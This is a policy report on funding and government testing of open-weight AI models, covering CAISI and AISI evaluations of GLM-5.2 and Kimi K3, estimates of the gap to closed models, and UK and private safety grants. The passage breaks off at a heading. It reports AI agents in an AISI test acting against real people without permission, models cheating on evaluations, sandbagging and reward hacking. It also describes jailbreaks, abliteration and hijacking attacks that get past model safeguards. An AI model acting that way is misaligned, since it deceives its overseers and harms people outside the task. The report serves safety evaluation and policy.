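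Hugging Face's download counts are of limited use for measuring the benefits of open models. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company may download it once and serve it to a million customers. The counts cover only the previous 30 days, so Miller and colleagues had to add up monthly records for 2024, and they had none for February or July. Many Chinese users download models from another site, ModelScope, so Hugging Face's counts may understate the use of Chinese models.

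In Miller and colleagues' data, downloads track research only weakly. GPT-2 still ranked first for downloads five years after its release. Falcon, a model family from the United Arab Emirates, ranked tenth, but only 12 of the 100 Falcon papers they reviewed had needed its weights. For Llama 2, which ranked 75th, the figure was 58. Some of the Falcon papers may have been about something else, since Miller and colleagues searched only for the name. Even so, a funder that used downloads to decide which models to support would have undervalued Llama 2.

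### How much of OMAI's work concerns safety

OMAI mostly pays for science and for building models, so it would be a mistake to count its $152 million as spending on AI risk. Ai2 lists eight projects and does not present any of them as safety work. When NSF announced the award, it named three initial uses. Two are discovering materials and predicting what proteins do. The third, fixing "core weaknesses" in language models, is the only one that might include safety.

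Infrastructure can still support research that its builders do not do. Matlin describes the Georgia Tech study as the kind of work AI safety researchers need, and says it would be impossible if they depended on private laboratories. Ai2 says other outside researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and passages that models had reused from human writing. Ai2 picked these few examples, so they do not show what share of Olmo's users study risks. Someone could find out by sorting the papers that use Olmo by purpose, much as Miller and colleagues sorted theirs by method.

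Setting aside five percent of the $152 million budget, or $7.6 million, would also help. That would pay for about 16 computing contracts the size of the one in the filtering study. Ai2 could use some of the money to release a filtered version of an Olmo model alongside the ordinary one, so that outside teams could attack both. If 82 percent of the original computing bill went on exploration that Ai2 did not need to repeat, the filtered version would add about 18 percent to that bill, plus the cost of the filter.

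## Government teams that test open-weight models

OMAI supplies models for researchers to study, but it does not test the models other developers release every month. CAISI, part of NIST in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are permanent teams that do this testing. In the summer of 2026, both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and CAISI posted the results on its website on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Private firms were faster. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described tests by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. The results of CAISI's broader tests were less favourable to the model.

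### What CAISI measured

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general capability, hacking, safeguards and agent security, which is how well an AI agent resists instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or document.

Test scores are hard to compare over time, because testers have to replace tests that have become too easy. CAISI therefore borrows item response theory from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. For a model with capability θ and a task with difficulty δ,

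probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI plots capability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task and succeeds 91 percent of the time.

CAISI fitted the general scale to 35 models and 15 sets of tests. A model does not need results from every test, so new and old models can share a scale. But a single number hides how a model's abilities vary between areas, which is a good reason for CAISI's separate hacking scale. To convert a score into a time lag, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with a similar score.

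By this method, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Newer closed models were well ahead on some tests and level on others:

| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
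|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a browser's software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

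The science and mathematics tests are now too easy to show differences between these models. PortBench still shows differences, and CAISI keeps the benchmark's tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but when CAISI ran its own software test, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the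 answers were correct. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones.

All of this describes what people can get out of GLM-5.2 by prompting it. Anyone who hosts the model can bypass its safeguards, for example through abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the tendency to refuse. For this reason, CAISI called its safeguard results a lower bound. It did not test copies with the refusals removed.

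### AISI's short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, which it tests in two ways. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit experts with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

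AISI also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and then stalled around step 11. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

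Together the results put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It considers the results from the simulated networks weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

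The next open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one run out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot had released the weights in November, about five months after the closed model came out. The delay had barely changed since July, but the open-weight models had become considerably more capable.

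### Why estimates of the gap differ

The research group Epoch AI also measures the gap, using an index that combines many tests and has a version for hacking. In October 2026, Barry compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on the hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, a closed model from March scored 157, and two from April scored 162 and 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

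*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

| Estimate | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
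| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count to different dates. Raschka counted 93 days up to the day of writing. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and grew daily after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI also counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already several weeks old. Counting to late August, when Z.ai had planned to publish the model's weights, shortens the gap to about five months, well within AISI's range.

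The choice of tests also affects the measured gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post by a team that runs its own benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Developers may train on public tests or tune their models to them. Tests can also overstate the gap when a company hosts an open-weight model badly, which lowers its scores.

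The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months on its general index in early 2026, but about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. AISI says its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so officials worried about biological weapons would need a separate estimate.

### How much time the gap leaves

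The policymaking runway depends on the gap on the day the weights are released. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that officials need eight months to notice a new capability, judge it and restrict it. By AISI's 2025 figures, they might have finished two months early or two months late. By its 2026 figures, they would be one to four months late. By Epoch AI's published figure, they would be one or two months late, but closer to three if the count stops in August.

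Raschka's 64-day lag would leave almost no time for new rules. But it is based on a general score, which is a poor reason to restrict a model because it could rise through better mathematics or writing. The figure is more useful as a warning that the lag could be only about two months in some subjects. Raschka also counts from the public release of closed models, and laboratories may have had equally capable models in private before that. The June 2026 order on testing lets the US government see some models up to 30 days before release, which could extend the 64 days to as many as 94.

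AISI describes the gap as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. A few months is useful because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar help. They will also have to distribute repairs faster. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

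### Staff, money and machines

A testing team needs people who can build tests, run large models and judge the results. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but that figure is old and AISI has since taken on much more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called CAISI, the American centre, "tiny". CAISI recruits through ordinary federal hiring and also takes guest researchers, which lets it bring in specialists it could not employ permanently.

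Some of those specialists need security clearance. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives. A biologist has to check whether the answers would work, and publishing a confirmed list of the correct ones would be dangerous.

CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 came out of $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's total for the year at about $15 million, because it also had a share of a $10 million government technology loan. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would need $26 million a year, more than the $20 million in the House bill to make CAISI permanent. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House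 science director told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources.

Paying for a model's output takes little of this. At advertised prices, one run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so the budget per run still affects the result. AISI has also published optstop, a tool that continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops it when more runs would add little.

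Hosting takes more effort. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it rented, using three recent types of Nvidia processor. A commercial host might have added filters or made errors that changed the results. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly. For Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public, the two institutes said the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so that estimate was less certain than those for other models.

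Teams also need to replace private tests regularly, because models come close to full marks or find ways to cheat. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read the records of what a model did as well as check its score. AISI has released tools that help with this, including Inspect Scout and Transect.

AISI's most widely useful tool is probably Inspect, a free testing framework it published in April 2024. It handles prompts, tools and scoring, so a team can write a test once and run it on many models. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent to test GLM-5.2 and rebuilt ExploitBench with the framework. Sharing Inspect saves a new institute months of programming and makes results from different countries easier to compare, though a fault in it could affect all those results.

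Tests of hacking agents also need strong isolation. During a routine test in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It published a report on the incident and later changed the security of its test environment. A university running similar tests would also have to pay for such precautions.

### Late tests, national interests and tampering

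CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 three weeks too late to influence its release. The institutes published their results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, but only because the company had first offered the model as a service. Four days is enough to warn people but not to do much else. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Both developers chose to delay releasing their weights.

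The better reply to this criticism is NTIA's point that closed models give governments an early warning. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, months before GLM-5.3 came close to it on Epoch AI's hacking index. A late test of an open-weight model still helps organisations decide whether to use it, and it measures how much warning time governments had.

Critics also have reason to worry that the results serve American trade policy. CAISI's areas of focus include tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of American AI (NIST, 2026). According to the centre's website, its tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so they cannot separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open release. Including an American open-weight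 model such as gpt-oss would have helped.

In CAISI's defence, it published its methods and reported results that favoured Z.ai, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. AISI tested the model's hacking ability on separate tasks and reached the same conclusion. Other governments can also check the work, since anyone can download the weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

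If governments don't test open-weight models, the developers' competitors may do it instead. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic gains customers if people believe it. Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which had already found GLM-5.3 highly capable at hacking.

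CAISI's independence has become less secure. In June, Senator Budd's office wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Its director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre published several assessments that summer, but by November it had stopped publishing research and still had no permanent leader. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unpublished tests can still inform the government, but they don't help outside researchers or the hospitals and companies that run these models.

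The largest technical gap in the tests is that they leave out tampering. This omission may matter less than it seems for hacking, because GLM-5.2 helped to build exploits without any tampering and AISI got around DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. Further training could still make a model better at hacking, and AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not try to improve their performance. In biology, where models refuse more requests, testing with prompts alone could miss much more.

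AISI runs some tampering tests. In October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein-design models whose developers had filtered the training data. The filtering worked and left useful abilities intact, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. Running such tests on every major language model would require far more computing power, as well as carefully guarded biological data. CAISI could begin by repeating its existing biology questions on a copy of each model with the refusals removed, which would require no dangerous training data.

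## Britain's grants and computing awards

AISI also pays researchers outside government. Since 2024 it has run three grant schemes for research on AI safety and security, worth about £36 million in total. Separately, the British government has offered about £1.5 million in computing time and other support to people who build open-source AI tools.

| Scheme | Total | Support per project | Who could apply |
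|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £4 million (first phase) | Up to £200,000 | UK-based organisations, with foreign partners |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000–£200,000 | Universities and nonprofits in any country |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000–£1 million | Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams in any country |
| Open-Source AI Builder Fund | 160,000 GPU-hours | 10,000–20,000 GPU-hours | Teams from one hackathon |
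| Open-Source AI Fellowship | £1 million | A post in a government AI team | AI specialists |

Some of this money comes from outside Britain's public sector. Companies, charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, and Meta paid for the fellowship.

### The safety grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the systemic safety grants in October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The grants pay for research on what can go wrong when hospitals, banks and other institutions depend on AI. The government announced £8.5 million for them in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects. AISI received more than 300 applications. According to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose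 20.

One grant went to a project on overseeing language models in medicine. Another went to Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating and learning from AI accidents. François and colleagues had called for attention to people who are harmed by AI even though they never use it, and these grants fund research in settings where that happens.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to the concerns of Casper and colleagues. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put its budget at £5 million. The fund's subjects include cyberattacks, other misuse of AI, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a study of tampering would have fitted well. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page also invited proposals on other topics if the research would not happen without the money.

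The Alignment Project is much larger and has a different purpose. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the challenges of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and of designing systems that do not attempt them. Both concern a model that misbehaves by itself. A criminal who retrains an open-weight model to help with an attack poses almost the opposite problem, because the model then does what its user wants.

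The Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is an average of about £450,000 per project. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

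OpenAI says that its contribution does not influence which projects are selected and only allows the Project to fund more proposals that have already passed vetting. AISI wrote the rules for the first round before OpenAI joined, and they let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Those rules are compatible with OpenAI's statement, but a company that joined before the next round could have more influence over the selection.

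The date of that round is unclear. In February the government expected to open it in the summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Projects last one year by default, so a team that hired a researcher in early 2026 may need new funding by early 2027.

### From expression of interest to award

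Applicants to the Alignment Project first submitted a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest outlining the proposed research. According to *How to apply*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the first round accepted applications from 30 July to 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to reply by 17 September. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it with the resources requested. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101.

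Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal and budget with the help of a research sponsor, an expert who advises the team on its plan and may stay involved after the award. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals. About 60 percent of the shortlisted teams won a grant, compared with at most 7.5 percent of all applicants.

Successful teams had a week to sign a standard agreement that AISI would not negotiate, and had to begin within two weeks of signing. AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and requires a final report. A team that rents processors therefore has to pay for them first and claim the money later. A university can usually manage that, but a small team of independent researchers may not. AISI can pay in advance in exceptional cases, or provide computing credits, which avoid the problem.

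The Challenge Fund worked in much the same way, with an AISI researcher as the sponsor. It paid monthly to help small organisations, whereas the earlier arrangement was to pay at the end of a project, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* listing. AISI aimed to answer an expression of interest within four weeks, allow about two weeks for the full application, and decide within another four, making about ten weeks in total. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025).

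AISI had hoped to decide on the Alignment Project's grants by 19 November 2025, but the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after applications opened. If the research then takes a year, this kind of grant is too slow for studying a particular open-weight model while it is still among the best. It suits research on methods that will also apply to later models.

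Sponsorship also limits how many applications AISI can handle. It says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and it had 101 shortlisted teams to help in one round while also testing new models. AISI has not said why it is unlikely to repeat the programme in 2026, but the demands on its researchers may be one reason.

### How many projects concern open-weight models

None of the 20 systemic safety grants mentions open-weight or open-source models in its title, while six mention AI agents. Titles are only a rough guide, since a team may experiment on open-weight models without mentioning them there, and many academics have little choice but to use them if they want to study a model's internals.

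The official pages on the Challenge Fund name no recipients, so its contribution is harder to judge. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three grants, and Stanford's MS&E department describes two more. None of the five is specifically about open weights, but five grants are too few to say much about all 60.

Two of the projects AISI describes could still help open-weight developers, because they concern how models are trained. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that tracks how trustworthy its web data are, partly so that it learns fewer undesirable traits from human writing. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models. AISI doesn't say in its description of either project whether the benefits would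 survive tampering.

Two other grants are more relevant to open release. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London received a systemic safety grant for C3Infer, a framework for confidential and certified inference (running a trained model). AISI's summary of the portfolio includes work on sharing AI models securely. If developers could let people run a model on other machines without exposing its weights, they would have an option between keeping the model closed and releasing the weights for download, much like the hardware locks in Casper and colleagues' agenda. This approach would not protect weights that are already public.

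The other is an Alignment Project grant to Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta. Kong wants to know whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to deceive people or cheat at its tasks after release (CIFAR, 2026). Kong is looking for statistical methods that need few examples, but may conclude that more fundamental safeguards are necessary. A company could apply such a correction to a closed model for every user at once, whereas old copies of an open-weight model would remain uncorrected and anyone could train the correction out of new ones.

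The computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study cost about £366,000, more than the largest Challenge Fund grant. At the British public rate, a £200,000 grant would pay for four training runs of the size in that study, with nothing left for salaries. It would be plenty for a team that attacks existing models, and AISI could add computing time in some cases. The Alignment Project could have paid for the whole filtering study, but the study's subject, misuse of biology, was outside the project's main purpose. Britain therefore offered outside researchers larger grants for work on misalignment than for work on misuse.

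AISI studies open-weight models itself, so the gap is in what it has paid others to do.

### Help for people who build open tools

The government's support for open-source AI grew out of Hack for Impact, a hackathon that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran with NVIDIA in June 2026. Hundreds of developers used open data from the City of London to build tools for public services and city infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised not to leave the best projects "stuck at prototype".

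*Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026) describes the Builder Fund, which offers 160,000 GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing service for AI. The total is worth just over £500,000. Each project would receive 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly £31,000 to £63,000, so the fund could support 8 to 16 projects. The smaller awards would not cover one of the filtering study's training runs, but most builders can adapt an existing model instead of training one.

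Some teams also get mentors from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government group that builds AI tools for public services. The Mozilla Foundation provides a £10,000 stipend, which Alford describes as split between the mentored teams. If there are ten teams, each may get only £1,000. Ten developers under 30 will also join a board, chaired by the AI minister, that advises DSIT on its dealings with open-source developers.

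The £1 million fellowship places AI specialists in i.AI. Meta gave the money to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to Greenberg's *Meta Backs £1M Public Sector Open-source AI Fellowship*, fellows might build translation tools for national security work, speed up planning decisions, or extend Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. They concentrate on open models, which could cost taxpayers less. Meta publishes such models, so it has an interest in governments coming to depend on them.

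Caddy, an open-source assistant for call centres, is an example of the kind of tool the government hopes to get. It finds relevant guidance for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice while they handle calls about debt or legal rights. In early tests covering 1,000 calls, it could halve response times, and advisers could use 80 percent of its answers unchanged. The other 20 percent needed some revision, so it matters that a trained adviser reads the answers first.

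None of these schemes has a published requirement for safety work. To receive computing time, a team has to pass the research funding agency's eligibility checks and show that it can develop its project further. Work that benefits the public gets priority. Mentoring is meant to turn projects into reusable public tools, and the stipend rewards social impact. Mentors may well raise safety, and a department that adopts a tool may run its own checks, but a team could use its entire award without testing anything except whether the tool works.

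### Whether builders can get money for testing

The two kinds of support are barely connected. The Builder Fund was open only to hackathon teams, and its terms don't link its awards to AISI grants. By the time it started, all three safety schemes had closed to applications. The Challenge Fund accepted only universities, other research bodies and nonprofits, so an informal hackathon team would have been ineligible even before the deadline. The Alignment Project accepted independent teams, but a test of whether a benefits assistant gives wrong advice would have been a poor fit. The systemic safety grants were the closest match in subject, but their deadline had passed in November 2024.

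Builders could use part of their computing awards for testing. One of the filtering study's long attacks took 34 GPU-hours, so three would use about one percent of a 10,000-hour award, at least for a model of similar size. Exhaustive testing would not fit within the award, because 300 such attacks would take 10,200 GPU-hours. People who know which tests to run and how to read the results are scarcer than computing time. AISI has such people, and its testing framework, Inspect, is free.

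Requiring teams to test every tool for tampering would be hard to justify, however. If a team builds a planning assistant on an open-weight model that anyone can already download, a criminal gains almost nothing by tampering with the assistant's copy. The assistant adds risk through ordinary failures. It may invent a planning rule, reveal someone's personal details or follow instructions hidden in a document. A few weeks of testing with its intended users would reveal more of these failures than a large computing budget would. Tampering tests are easier to justify when a team trains a new model or adds sensitive data, as a fellow working on a national security tool might.

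O'Brien and colleagues used a British public supercomputer for their tampering tests, but their team included AISI staff. A group of builders without such contacts has no obvious way to get the same access.

In October 2026 NVIDIA pledged $250 million of computing over five years to British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). At $1.30 to the pound, the average of $50 million a year is worth about 77 times the Builder Fund. The laboratories could use the computing to test agents that run on open-weight models, but builders of open tools would benefit only if a university worked with them.

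### Defences that work whichever model is misused

On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor announced a package of more than £600 million, much of it for defences against biological threats and cyberattacks. These defences help whether an attacker uses an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI at all.

The largest item for biological defence is a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring disease and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures against priority pathogens. If somebody retrained an open-weight model to help make a pathogen, early detection and a treatment would make any resulting outbreak easier to contain.

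A new £70 million centre will use AI to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and across the economy. Another £60 million will go to a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend computer systems. The Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. Teams that build open security tools might be able to apply, so the fund could give some open-source builders money for safety work.

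The Biosecurity Lab is still mostly a plan. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the government named no director, site or start date, and did not say how long the £100 million has to last. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more in credits, access to models and technical support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the lab's initial tasks as detecting threats earlier and speeding up the development of countermeasures. These tasks do not include testing what people could do with tampered open-weight models. Credits for closed models could help the lab make the comparisons needed to assess marginal risk, but to retrain an open model it would need its own processors or the computing time in OpenAI's offer.

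The package includes an additional £120 million for AISI, which is the part most likely to pay for research on open-weight models. The sum is more than three times the combined value of AISI's three grant schemes. The Treasury wants it spent on testing, research and technical standards, but has not said how much, if any, will go to researchers outside the institute.

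## Grants from AI developers and foundations

Some private grants are specifically for research on open-weight models. In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 per project in compute credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The company had released the first of its open-weight Inkling models in July, but its later models may not be open, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

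The credits pay for Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for retraining models. Researchers supply the data and the training method, and the company runs the training on its machines. Thinking Machines describes such services as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights, because the provider can still monitor how people use a model and cut off anyone who abuses it.

### What the company wants researchers to study

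The call cites Casper and colleagues' agenda and covers some of the same topics. One of the call's three areas is making models safer to release, including through safeguards that remain effective after retraining and filters that detect dangerous text even after someone has paraphrased or disguised it. The company also welcomes evidence that a lasting defence is impossible.

Another area is how models come to misbehave without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The company wants to know whether ordinary retraining by well-meaning users could have the same effect, which matters for open-weight models because many people retrain them. This area also includes reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task.

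The last area is measuring and forecasting risk. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure budget. Thinking Machines wants to know how fast safeguards fail as an attacker uses more time, data or effort, so that a developer could compare what a hobbyist and a well-funded group could do. It also asks whether small training runs can predict the results of large ones. If they can, universities could answer some questions that now require a developer's budget.

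### An experiment on defence and attack

A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. But the company suspects that sorting alerts, detecting intruders and hardening systems mostly help defenders, while writing exploits and avoiding detection mostly help attackers. It proposes training a model on defensive skills and measuring each side's gain separately.

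A team would first give the model two sets of tests, one of defensive tasks and one of attacks. It would then train the model on defensive work and repeat both sets. The result of interest is

gap = (D₁ − D₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

where D is the defence score, A is the attack score, and 0 and 1 mean before and after training. Suppose the defence score rises from 40 to 60 and the attack score from 30 to 35. The gap is 15 points in favour of defenders.

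That could be misleading if the training taught the model to attack but also discouraged it from doing so. To check, the team could retrain both the original model and the defensive one on the same examples of attacks. If the original then scores 45 and the defensive model 62, the defensive training raised the score an attacker could get by 17 points, and the gap shrinks to 3. The team would also have to rule out sandbagging, where a model performs worse because it is being tested.

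Points on two different tests are not equivalent, so even a large gap between scores needs interpretation. The call cites BountyBench, a benchmark that estimates the effects of AI attackers and defenders in dollars. Epoch AI's test with Firefox fixes suggests that a model good at writing repairs may also help attackers, who can read the repairs before users install them. If a gap remained after these checks, a developer would have a way to make an open-weight model more useful to defenders without helping attackers as much.

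The experiment involves teaching a model to attack, which could conflict with Thinking Machines' rules. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers modified versions of its models as well as the originals, unless it agrees otherwise in writing. A careful team would get that agreement before starting.

### What the credits leave out

Applicants to Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* submit only a one-page summary, a list of the people involved and their CVs. The deadline was 25 September 2026, and the company planned to review proposals within a week. AISI's Alignment Project, by comparison, took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing awards. Thinking Machines judges whether a proposal is relevant to safety and likely to succeed, whether its tests measure what they are supposed to, and whether other people could easily reuse the method. Successful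 applicants get up to six months of model access and support, with regular check-ins.

The credits cannot cover a researcher's salary, so the grant suits a team whose researchers are already funded. They also cannot cover experts' fees, although the company notes that labelling hazardous data often takes scarce specialist knowledge. A team building a biology filter, for example, would have to find biologists some other way.

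The credits also don't cover training a model from scratch, because Tinker retrains existing models. A team could retrain a model on text that passed a filter to see what dangerous abilities it still picked up, but this would not show how a model would turn out if it had never seen the text the filter removed, which is the question O'Brien and colleagues studied. Their computing contract alone cost $476,000, more than nine times the largest grant.

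University overhead is another cost. Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), a university that charges for administration must waive the charge, pay it from other funds or turn the grant down. A 40 percent charge on $50,000 of credits would be $20,000 in cash. In June the company offered more generous terms, $100,000 in cash with up to 10 percent for overhead, according to its *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026).

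The safety grants also exclude paid government employees, except those at academic institutions. The filtering study's team included AISI staff, who would have been ineligible.

### Who controls publication

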